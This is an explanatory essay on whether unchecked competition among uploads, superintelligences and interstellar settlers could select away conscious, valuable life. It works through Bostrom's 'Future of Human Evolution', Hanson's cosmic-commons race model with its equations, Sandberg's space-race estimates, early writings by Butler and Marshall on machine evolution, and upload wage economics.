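# Could competition between superintelligent agents destroy valuable life?

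## What the worry is, and how selection works

People who think about the far future have long worried that unchecked competition could strip the world of whatever makes life worth having. The competitors they imagine have much better technology than ours. They might include superintelligences (machines or other agents far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task), uploads (human minds that run as software and can therefore copy themselves), and whole civilisations spreading from star to star. Suppose that some of these agents spend part of their resources on things they enjoy or love, while their rivals put everything into growth and power. The rivals grow a little faster, so given enough time they own nearly everything. The universe might then be full of clever, expanding agents that get nothing out of their existence.

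This slow loss could happen without any accident or malfunction. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguished it from sudden catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war. He did not predict it. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has led from single cells to conscious minds and rising prosperity, it will keep leading somewhere good. Bostrom replied that much of this progress may have been luck, and that we would see a lucky record whatever the odds. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to look back on their own history would still live on one of the exceptions. He added that even if the progress so far was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it could change.

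In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith listed some features of competition without defining it strictly. Agents on both sides want something scarce (two colliding rocks do not compete). They try out strategies, through planning or random variation, and the outcome depends on more than luck. Carlsmith cares most about cases where each win brings more power for the next contest. War, evolution and rivalry between firms all fit the description.

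Selection is the process by which types that copy or spread faster come to make up more of a population. A type's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves in a given environment, so a fitter type isn't necessarily a better one. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think the world was better for it.

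Much also depends on whether one power can overrule the rest. In a multipolar world, several independent powers compete and none can. The opposite is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation and the division of land. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So, in principle, could a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

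In this debate, "valuable life" can include minds without human bodies. Bostrom writes that it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. He cares first whether anyone is conscious and has a welfare that can go well or badly, and then whether their life contains things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, friendship and sport. Carlsmith's list overlaps with this one and adds beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering. He compares the danger to a very intense job that gives staff only as much holiday as keeps them working, and suggests that under enough pressure, consciousness itself might turn out to be a kind of holiday. These lists are loose, and people who disagree about ethics will write different ones, but the worry requires only the weaker claim that power and goodness are different things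 and that one can exist without the other.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic if it is conscious and spends some of its resources on things worth having for their own sake. Such agents can lose in two senses. They can die out as their rivals gradually take over all their resources. This is how competition between species usually ends. Or they might survive forever, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

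Bostrom regards the milder outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served a better purpose. He allows that strictly enforced property rights might protect whatever the eudaemonic agents owned at the start. The loss would then be confined to resources nobody had yet claimed, but those make up most of the universe.

However, a shrinking share is a poor measure of harm on its own. Bostrom grants later in the same paper that agents without inner life could be good for the eudaemonic ones if they increased total resources enough. A tenth of a vast economy can support more worthwhile lives than the whole of a small one. So the milder outcome is a disaster compared with what might have been, but it may still be better than the present. We can't use the theory of selection to decide which comparison matters, because that is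 an ethical question.

### How fast a small advantage works

The theory does say how quickly a type takes over. Take two types of agent that copy themselves. One leaves 1% more copies per generation than the other and starts as one in a million. Write p for its share of the population, q for the other type's share, and w for its relative fitness, here 1.01. Each generation multiplies the ratio p/q by w, so that after t generations

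ln(p/q at generation t) = ln(p/q at the start) + t × ln(w)

Biologists use this equation on real organisms. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* applies it to strains of a bacterium that fruit flies inherit from their mothers. The strains with a disadvantage of about 26% per generation had disappeared by generation 20.

In the example the starting ratio is about one in a million, and its natural logarithm is −13.8. When the favoured type makes up half the population the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero. Each generation adds ln(1.01), or 0.00995, so the climb takes about 1,390 generations. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is some 35,000 years, several times the whole history of farming. For software that copies itself once a day it is under four years. One day is not an outlandish figure, since Bostrom thought a population of uploads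 might double in days or less. The same sum for other advantages gives:

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | At 25 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 13,800 | about 345,000 years | about 38 years |
| 1% | about 1,390 | about 35,000 years | under 4 years |
| 10% | about 145 | about 3,600 years | about 5 months |

The favoured type's initial rarity does little to protect the slower type. If the favoured type starts as one in a billion instead of one in a million, it needs only about 690 more generations. It is also easy to overlook for most of that time, since even from one in a million it takes about 930 of the 1,390 generations to reach 1% of the population. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes the same observation about advantageous genes in microbes, and adds that chance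 matters while copies are few. A type with only a handful of copies can die out through bad luck despite its advantage.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the advantage stays at 1% however common the type becomes. Unlike bacteria in a fly, intelligent agents can discuss a type that is overtaking them and decide how to respond. They might copy the winning trick, tax it, outlaw it or go to war over it, and any of these could shrink the advantage before the type takes over.

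The equation also tracks only each type's share of the population, not its absolute numbers. While there is room to expand, both types can multiply, and the slower one loses only in Bostrom's milder sense. Once all the available resources are in use, one type can gain resources only if the other loses them, so a type whose share falls also shrinks in number.

### The spread of farming

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of agriculture as an example of competition pushing people into a way of life that few of them would have chosen. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

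Recent work on ancient DNA supports the part of this account about replacement, at least for Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted simulations to archaeological dates and to the ancestry of 618 early Europeans. Farming advanced about a kilometre a year into land where, by the estimates they used, hunter-gatherers lived at a twentieth of the farmers' density. They concluded that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer to farming each year. Farming crossed the continent mainly because farmers had children and moved, with imitation playing a small part, so its spread was a case of selection in the strict sense.

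The farmers were not thriving as individuals. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, from Europe to the Americas, found that adults became shorter, although in some regions height held steady or rose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation, which is a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and more infection in settled villages. Diseases caught from animals may have come later than once thought. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) screened the remains of 1,313 people and detected such diseases only from about 6,500 years ago, thousands of years after the first crops. Meanwhile, births rose by an estimated two per woman, according to *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, so fitness increased while welfare declined.

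Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition shapes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The resulting world must be lastingly and significantly different from the one its dominant actors would have picked if they could. This definition leaves open whether the result is good. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, and compromises that leave every party somewhat dissatisfied.

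Farming passes that test only with some qualification. LaPolice and colleagues note that local hunter-gatherers in Anatolia took up farming themselves, so people chose it locally, though they did not choose a world of farmers. The damage was also partly temporary. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) compared 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described stunted growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. The early farmers were short and sick, but they still had conscious lives, with friends and children. The case is good evidence that competition can override what people want, but much weaker evidence that it can remove everything of value.

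Many inefficient practices survive today, which seems to be evidence against such selection. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons not to rely on this evidence. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, which leaves room for inefficient choices, but growth in income per head must stop if a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth. Population could then catch up and bring back the Malthusian condition, in which income per head is just enough to survive and reproduce. Second, selection is slow, and technology has recently changed so fast that no practice has had time to spread everywhere before the conditions that favoured it disappeared. If technical progress ever levels off, a favoured practice can finish spreading.

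### Early statements about machines

The idea that machines might join such a contest is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after *The Origin of Species* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to humans as plants and animals were shaped by natural selection. He argued that they were improving far faster than any animal, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

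Butler then reassured his readers that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This is limited comfort, because a farmer who depends on his sheep has good reason to keep them numerous and healthy, but no particular reason to keep them free. Butler also said the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought might happen because "man's interest lies in that direction". Owners profit from machines that need fewer attendants. His letter ends, perhaps not quite seriously, with a call to destroy every machine at once. His argument about dependence has lasted longer than that proposal, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests it in a mathematical model.

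Butler did not settle on one view. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces his thinking from an 1865 letter, in which machines extend the human body and improve the species, to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines live off their makers like parasites and people keep breeding better ones out of commercial interest. The paper also describes a talk written in about 1867 by the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics. Marshall imagined a machine that builds others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and natural selection, he wrote, "would thus be in full operation". His account includes everything the theory of natural selection requires, but it did not appear in the scientific literature until 1994.

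By 1991, computer viruses had made self-copying programs a practical nuisance. The Los Alamos physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alietta Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years, and they thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. One of their examples was a NASA study of mining machines that would build copies of themselves on the Moon from the aluminium they dug up. A first delivery of 100 tonnes would be enough to start the process.

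Farmer and Belin also saw that this sort of evolution would be quick, because an organism that can read and edit its own design can give its offspring whatever it has learned to want. A giraffe, by contrast, cannot pass on a neck it has stretched. In the 1% example, a designer would not have to wait for a lucky mutation and could produce an improved type in quantity, with a large advantage from the first day. The same power could also keep unwanted types from appearing, provided that whoever holds it wants to use it that way and their competitors do the same.

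Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to make artificial life steadily more capable, until it matched or surpassed humans and perhaps competed with them. They did not think humans should simply resist this. If the work went well, the successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures", and rejecting them without further thought would be shallow anthropocentrism. But they feared artificial life developed for war. Self-reproducing weapons might be "literally out of our control" once in place, and a war between artificial armies would destroy the countries that built them and leave behind life forms more hostile than their makers. They hoped treaties would suppress such weapons before the first one existed, because afterwards even a general agreement to dismantle them might come too late.

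## The race to settle space (1998)

Selection needs room and time, and it would have both in a civilisation that spread from star to star. Such a civilisation could keep expanding for billions of years, through settlements too far apart to govern one another. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that the settlers at the front would be those who put everything they have into moving forward, because anyone who spent resources on something else would have fallen behind long before.

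Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no trace of alien civilisations, even though the universe is so old and so large that such civilisations have had ample time to reach us. This absence is known as the Great Silence. He was most puzzled by how many of the universe's resources seemed to go unused. He cited a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light, although one might expect an advanced civilisation to collect much more. Astronomers had mostly explained the silence with their own guesses about alien societies. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they got far. Hanson wanted to replace such guesses with economics, and his model's implications for the loss of valuable life are largely a by-product.

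### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars, which hold the useful resources. A colony begins when a seed lands at an oasis. The colony uses the resources there to build an economy, then sends out seeds of its own. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter for general readers, Hanson wrote that a seed could be anywhere from the size of a grain of pollen to the size of a battleship. It might carry a single mind, or the information for building trillions of them.

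Settlement becomes a race if nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against settlers who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The settlers' values must also vary, or be able to change, and their colonies must be free to act on them. The process must run long enough for selection to separate fast settlers from slow ones. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, so no colony can win with a better invention.

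The model describes a colony's success with three quantities. R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, and it grows the longer the colony waits. C is the cost of launching one more seed. A, the mortality, is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip on average, and it rises with distance. The colony can launch R/C seeds, of which one in A survives, so the growth per generation is

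G = R / (C × A)

Every choice the colonists make trades these quantities off against time. If they wait longer, they can build more seeds, but they leave later. Longer flights mean fewer stops but more deaths on the way. They can also build faster or tougher seeds, but each one takes more resources.

### Why the frontier spends everything

Write x for the length of a hop and T for the time between one landing and the next, which includes both growing at the oasis and flying. A line of colonies that keeps repeating the same hop advances at a speed of x/T. The leading line is the one that solves this problem:

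maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

If G is below 1, the line dies out. If G is above 1, each colony has seeds to spare, and a rival line could turn that surplus into speed by launching a little earlier or aiming at a slightly more distant oasis. The rival would pull ahead while still replacing itself in every generation. At the front, therefore, G is exactly 1. However many seeds a colony launches, an average of one survives to found another colony. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own.

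This step squeezes out everything else. A colony that devotes some of its resources to music, or to looking after its weaker members, has less left for seeds. Since G leaves no room for a shortfall, the colony must compensate by waiting longer or taking shorter hops, both of which slow it down.

By the same logic, what Hanson calls hardness, a seed's ability to survive the flight, is enormously valuable. Suppose every light-year kills the same fraction of the seeds still flying, and only one in a trillion completes the trip. Then one in a million gets halfway, because a million times a million is a trillion. A seed twice as hard faces only as much danger on the whole trip as a plain seed faces on half of it, so a million of the harder seeds are worth a trillion plain ones. If hardness doubles again, a thousand are enough. In this case, a colony should be willing to use up to a million times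 as many resources per seed for the first doubling alone. Shielding can therefore absorb a great deal of the frontier's wealth, however rich the frontier becomes.

### A colony that keeps half for itself

Hanson's formula for the speed of the frontier becomes simple if a colony's resources grow at a steady rate g per year and its seeds die at a steady rate b per light-year. Count resources in units of the price of one seed, and let a new colony start with one unit. After s years it has e^(gs) units. For a hop of x light-years the mortality is e^(bx), so G = 1 requires gs = bx, or a wait of bx/g years. The flight takes another x/v years at speed v. Adding the two times and dividing by x gives the time the frontier needs per light-year:

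1/w = 1/v + b/g

where w is the speed of the frontier. It is always lower than the speed of the seeds, because the colonists have to stop and grow.

As an illustration, suppose seeds fly at 0.9c (90% of the speed of light), with b = 0.1 per light-year, g = 0.5 per year and hops of 50 light-years. Each colony needs to launch about 148 seeds for one to survive, which takes 10 years of growth. The flight takes another 55.6 years, so the frontier advances 50 light-years every 65.6 years, a speed of about 0.763c.

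If another line of colonies keeps half of its resources for living well and spends the other half on seeds, it needs twice the wealth before it can launch. Wealth doubles every 1.39 years at this growth rate, so these colonies leave 1.39 years later on every hop and spread about 2% slower. The delay is unnoticeable after one hop, but after a million years and some 15,000 hops, they are about 15,800 light-years behind. They have lost the frontier completely, because they reach each new region roughly 21,000 years after the other settlers have taken the best oases.

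The timing of the spending matters as well as the amount. If the colonists spend half of their income on pleasure while they are still building, their growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the wait doubles to 20 years, and the line becomes about 13% slower. But a colony that starts to live well only after its seeds have left does not slow the line. This leaves room for the later reply that settlers with good values could race first and enjoy themselves afterwards.

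The length of the hop in the example is arbitrary, because perfectly steady growth and mortality give the same frontier speed for any hop. Hanson's full model restricts the length, because growth slows as a colony uses up its best resources, and frontier colonists launch only once the slowdown has begun. Hanson concluded that if our descendants ever join such a race, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here starts to slow.

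### The colonists who fall behind

Even colonists that race perfectly can have bad luck, such as a seed that lands late or an oasis that turns out worse than expected. Over many generations, these accidents leave most colonists far behind the front, where they face congestion because more and more of the oases they aim for turn out to be taken.

In Hanson's model, each generation of laggards adapts by staying longer at its oasis before launching, considering poorer kinds of oasis, and working harder to find out which ones are free. If the hardness of seeds is fixed, later generations also send more of them at lower speeds. These changes slow the laggards further. But Hanson assumes they have inherited their ancestors' values, so they care about the front and very little about where they are. In the 2008 chapter he adds that they would eagerly give up a safe middling speed for a small chance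 of catching up.

The colonists would not settle down to build lasting civilisations, because they would not tolerate the slow growth that the leftover resources allow. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A few oases would escape by chance. He offered this as a possible answer to the Great Silence, since a wave of colonists may have passed through our region long ago and missed us. If so, astronomers should eventually find a distant wall of colonising activity, a shortage of the resources that support rapid growth, and perhaps abandoned mines and wrecked seeds.

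The silence is poor evidence for the model, because a simpler explanation fits it equally well. Hanson acknowledged that what we see in the sky would not be puzzling if hardly any star system ever gives rise to an expanding civilisation.

He also named perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis, the possibility of a slower second wave of settlers with different values. The volume a wave covers grows with the cube of its speed, so a wave at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half as much space. The colonists in the example who keep half their resources would reach 94% as much. Slower settlers would arrive second everywhere, but the racers might leave behind most of the starlight and most of the stars' mass, since large projects to gather them could take too long for anyone in a hurry. Whether later settlers could use these resources depends on whether any racers stay behind to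 defend them.

### Life on the frontier

Hanson gave the scenario at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He wrote that he was neither recommending this future nor warning against it. He compared the frontier colonists' lives to those of most wild plants and animals, and of people who lived at subsistence level through most of history. He thought the colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", because they would be used to a tough, competitive life.

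If that is right, the frontier still has some value. Hanson's frontier colonists might well be conscious, like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, even though they put almost everything they have into the race. But the model doesn't show whether they are conscious, because it describes only seeds, hops and growth rates, and a mindless replicator with the same growth rate would do just as well.

Competition might also favour some kinds of cooperation. Hanson suggests that related colonies could form a "thread" running back from the front, whose members keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Better-organised threads would waste fewer seeds and gradually take over more of the frontier. This selection would favour loyalty within a thread, but not kindness to outsiders.

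Hanson is more hopeful about the regions far behind the front, which make up most of settled space. Leaving a few people at an oasis after the seeds have gone puts a line of colonies at very little disadvantage in the race, so selection against doing so is weak. If even a small number stay and give up on catching the front, their descendants can refill the neighbourhood fairly quickly. Hanson also assumes that settled oases are easy to defend. An invader might be able to destroy one from a distance, but conquering it would take more resources than it would gain. So the first people to stay can remain indefinitely, and what they do with their time depends on values that the race has hardly shaped.

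This matters considerably for the moral question, because in the 2008 version life may fill the regions that the racers leave wasted in the 1998 version. The character of that life depends on what the racers happened to pass on to the people they left behind. Hanson called such choices "somewhat arbitrary". They could be good, but only if the racers still carried good values, or at least instructions to revive them, after thousands of generations of selection for speed.

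### What speed costs

No amount of energy can push a seed to the speed of light, so a race in which everyone tries to go faster seems ruinous. The kinetic energy of a seed of mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table gives this energy as a multiple of mc², the energy equivalent of the seed's mass.

| Speed | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Distance behind a light beam after a million years |
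|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.29 | 100,000 light-years |
| 0.99c | 6.09 | 10,000 light-years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,000 light-years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100 light-years |

Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes about 4.7 times as much energy for a 10% gain in speed. In the example above, if the resources needed for a seed depend only on this energy, a colony would have to grow for another 3.1 years to launch the faster seeds. The flight would be 5.1 years shorter, so the upgrade is worth it. Going on to 0.999c would take another 2.5 years of growth and save less than six months of flight, so a sensible racer would choose a speed between 0.9c and 0.999c.

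But that limit depends on the hops being short. On a flight of 50 light-years, a seed at 0.9999c arrives about 16 days before one at 0.999c. On a flight of a billion light-years, the faster seed arrives about 900,000 years earlier, which may well justify using three times the energy. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg calculated that over such a distance, settlers should be willing to delay their launch by a year for a speed gain of one part in a billion.

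Stopping a probe can be harder than launching it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how heavy a probe must be at launch to stop a 30-gram payload with its own rockets. With fusion rockets, it must weigh about 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light, nearly 14 tonnes from 80%, and over a billion tonnes from 99%. With antimatter rockets, it would need to weigh only 3.2 kilograms to stop from 99%, so the practical top speed depends heavily on engines that nobody has built. Other ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, could make stopping easier.

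Sandberg found that dust and radiation also limit a probe's speed. At these speeds, collisions with even thin interstellar gas heat the probe, and a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A long thin probe can go faster. But if seeds are made of ordinary matter, more energy doesn't help beyond some speed, and all competitors with enough resources will reach that speed.

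### Would the race burn much?

Hanson never estimated what fraction of the universe's resources would be lost, though the image of a burning commons suggests most of them. His results concern which settlers lead and how they behave, and they are consistent with losing nearly everything or less than a millionth.

Sandberg tested the claim and concluded that powering the expansion would use only a very small part of what settlers could reach. The volume they can harvest grows with the cube of distance, so they do not need to go far to collect a lot of energy. A single solar system could supply enough to launch probes at γ = 2. Launching them at γ = 100 million, far beyond what dust would allow, would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Launching trillions of 50-tonne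 probes at 0.9c would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. Those probes could reach 72% of the volume that light-speed travel would allow, and probes at 0.99c could reach 97%.

Those percentages describe what a single planner would gain from more speed. In a race to arrive first, however, a small advantage can decide who gets a whole galaxy. Sandberg considered two groups that start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans. The richer group can send a faster probe to every destination the poorer one chooses, and so take everything. Once both reach the maximum speed, extra energy no longer helps, but extra probes still might. Each one adds another chance of arriving first or surviving the trip, so the race can use up any amount of resources. Sandberg named this as an exception to his reassuring result.

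In 2026 people debated the point in an online forum, and one of them proposed a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends some amount c of what they own on the contest, and they split the new galaxy in proportion to their spending. The first player's payoff is

(0.5 − c₁) + c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

and the second player's has the same form. At equilibrium each spends 0.25, or half of everything they own, and each still gets half of the new galaxy. They finish with 0.75 galaxies apiece. If they had agreed to split it without a contest they would have had 1 apiece. With more players it gets worse. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, each spends 0.09 of a galaxy, which is 90% of their property, and together they destroy 45% of everything there was to have.

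The result depends on the size of the prize. If the two original players compete for a thousand galaxies, they use up everything they own, but that is only one galaxy out of 1,001. The loss becomes large again if the winners then stake their thousand galaxies on a further contest. The result also depends on how quickly a colony can turn a star into ships. The Sun will shine for about ten billion years, so a colony that launches after ten years can have used only about a billionth of the light its star will ever give. To use the rest in time, it would need a fast way of turning mass into energy, perhaps with small black holes. Sceptics in the debate therefore thought racers would leave most of a star's energy unused, and one participant who had spent time on the question put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources at about 30%. That estimate seems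 reasonable, given that nobody has a worked-out model of the fastest way to consume a star.

The other half of Hanson's worry would remain even if the racers burned only a millionth of the galaxy as fuel. They could still own the rest, and the fate of valuable life would then depend on what they wanted to do with it after the race.

### How many hops?

Selection for speed works over generations of colonies, so the number of generations matters a great deal. The example had 15,000 hops in a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg instead describe a civilisation that launches probes from one solar system straight to every reachable galaxy, using about six hours of the Sun's energy to get started. On arrival, each probe copies itself and sends the copies to the surrounding stars, so the expansion takes a couple of generations instead of thousands. Settlers who paused for an extra 1.39 years at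 each stop would lose less than three years in total, which would matter far less than accidents on the way. Values would also have little opportunity to change, and selection would have little opportunity to act on the changes, so nearly everything would depend on the values of whoever launched the first probes.

Hanson's 2008 chapter rules this out by assuming that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in a single voyage, so the fastest way to travel far is to stop often. The disagreement is about engineering. With the death rate in the example, only about one seed in 22,000 would survive a trip of 100 light-years. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests sending 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy, over distances of billions of light-years, which implies a death rate at least ten million times lower. Intergalactic space is much emptier than the space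 between stars, which makes long flights easier, but nobody has built a machine that can repair itself for a billion years. If long hops are impossible, Hanson's selection effect would operate over thousands of generations.

The model also requires values to pass fairly reliably from one colony to the next, because selection can only accumulate traits that are inherited. The first settlers must differ enough for some to be faster than others. Hanson thought that one or two groups determined to win whatever it took might be enough, given enough generations.

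An agreement to avoid the race would have to come early. While the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, a group that breaks away can expect richer, better-equipped pursuers to overtake it. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, a group with a head start can keep it. Messages and weapons travel no faster than light, and settlers near the front can dodge anything launched from far behind. Hanson therefore argued that the crucial time for coordination is when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. After enough different groups have left at high speed, people at home can no longer threaten or reward them. Sandberg reached the same view despite his doubts about the burning, and warned that major waste could follow if nobody set good ground rules before the settlers lost contact.

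## Minds that can be copied (2004–2016)

The colonists in the last example went through 15,000 generations of selection in a million years. Uploads that copied themselves once a day would go through as many in 41 years. A new copy needs only spare hardware, and it starts work at once with everything the original knew. Between 2004 and 2016, Bostrom, Hanson and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander each worked out what competition among such minds might do to them. They disagreed sharply about whether the result would be worth having.

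### Outsourcers and drudges

Bostrom's warning about lucky planets (he calls the problem an observation selection effect) concerns the past. He also offered two scenarios for how evolution could go wrong in the future while its products kept getting more complex and more intelligent.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that can rent a first-rate arithmetic module for its accounts has little reason to maintain its own. The same is true of language and, eventually, of decisions about its own life, because it can hire a module to scan its goals and manage its assets. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer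 to do their own thinking to people who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans. They are less efficient than other uploads, which displace them over time.

This process may end with no minds like ours left, only single modules and huge assemblies of them. Bostrom doubts that these would matter morally. We usually assume that a company or a state has no consciousness beyond that of its members, and we close companies without remorse when they stop being useful. Nor does anyone think it wrong to delete a single piece of code. Bostrom describes a society made up entirely of such things as "uninhabited", even though it could be extremely rich and inventive.

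The argument's doubtful step is that outsourcing would stay profitable until nobody was left. Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the size of firms by the cost of dealing with outsiders, which can make it cheaper to do a job in-house. The same might be true of minds. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module may work well only if engineers tailor it to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module. The most efficient unit might then be about as large and as integrated as a human mind. He replies that our minds may have this form because of the limits of neurons. A brain can't duplicate one of its parts or exchange large amounts of data with another brain. Without those limits, the best design could be very different. This shows that human-like minds might be outcompeted, which is all Bostrom claims.

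In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but lose everything they might have enjoyed. Such pleasures were useful to our ancestors, or at least accompanied things that were. In future, endless repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output might be more advantageous.

### Why incomes would fall

People today seem to be moving in the opposite direction. They have grown richer, work shorter hours than their great-grandparents, and have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom explains this as an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires no longer lead us to leave as many descendants as we could. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men want this. Evolution gave us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce many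 descendants until people invented contraception.

If technology and society stayed as they are, he argues, selection would eventually close the gap. Later generations might want children more strongly or come to dislike birth control. Culture could have the same effect faster, as with the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes contraception and whose women had about nine children each. On this view, small families and rising incomes are temporary.

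Biology also slows us down. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes well over a decade to mature. Copying removes both delays. Income per head is total output divided by population, so it falls whenever population grows faster than output. Suppose that an economy doubles its output every 30 days, far faster than any economy in history, while its uploads double their number every day. After t days, income per head has changed by a factor of

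2^(t/30 − t)

If the uploads start with a thousand times what they need to survive, they fall to subsistence level in just over ten days. A welfare programme that guaranteed every new copy an income would go bankrupt almost as quickly.

Settling space would only postpone the problem, because the volume within reach grows no faster than the cube of time. In an expansion at the speed of light, that volume would grow a thousandfold between year 1,000 and year 10,000. Over the same period, a population that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of more than a billion billion billion.

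Bostrom's 2004 argument depends on some uploads wanting to copy themselves without limit, though he thinks we can safely assume that a few would. Chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a way that wages could fall even if nobody wanted descendants. Its central claim, reprinted in *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, is that "with cheaply copyable labor, market wages fall". If an employer can rent out a digital worker for more than its hardware costs, making another copy is profitable. Each extra copy lowers the wage slightly, so copying remains profitable until the wage falls to about the cost of the hardware. Biological humans would have to compete at that wage, except where customers prefer to buy from a human.

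Although wages would be low, the owners of capital would receive practically all of a very large income, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the chapter's opening pages. The summary also describes an exception to the Malthusian argument. When new minds draw on a common pool of resources, the population grows until the pool is exhausted, but if parents have to endow their copies from their own wealth, a family that makes few copies can stay rich.

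The exception protects cautious families but doesn't change life for most minds. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, the next instalment, pointed out that most of the population would belong to families that divide their wealth among as many busy copies as possible. The cautious families would also need somebody to protect their property, possibly for a very long time.

### Play and art as signals

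Some habits that look wasteful are not a result of the disequilibrium. People danced and told jokes in the Stone Age, under much harsher selection than we face. Biologists explain many such habits as costly signals, which work because they are hard to fake. A peacock with a huge tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it. Similarly, a person who is funny or throws lavish parties may be showing intelligence, wealth or powerful friends. If future minds also need to advertise their qualities, competition might preserve play and art.

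Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. First, many of nature's most striking displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Second, uploads may have easier ways to prove their worth. Professional lenders already check a borrower's bank statements and largely ignore the borrower's watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, any displays that survive may be ugly, worthless or even harmful in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

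The argument about mates is incomplete, because allies, customers and enemies would still want to know whom they were dealing with. An obvious objection to the argument about auditing came up in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17*. If audits are so much better than displays, men should already be courting women with certificates from accountants. Readers suggested that the first man to try it would look odd, and that waving a bank statement shows a lack of social skill. Displays such as telling a good joke can also demonstrate qualities that are difficult to certify.

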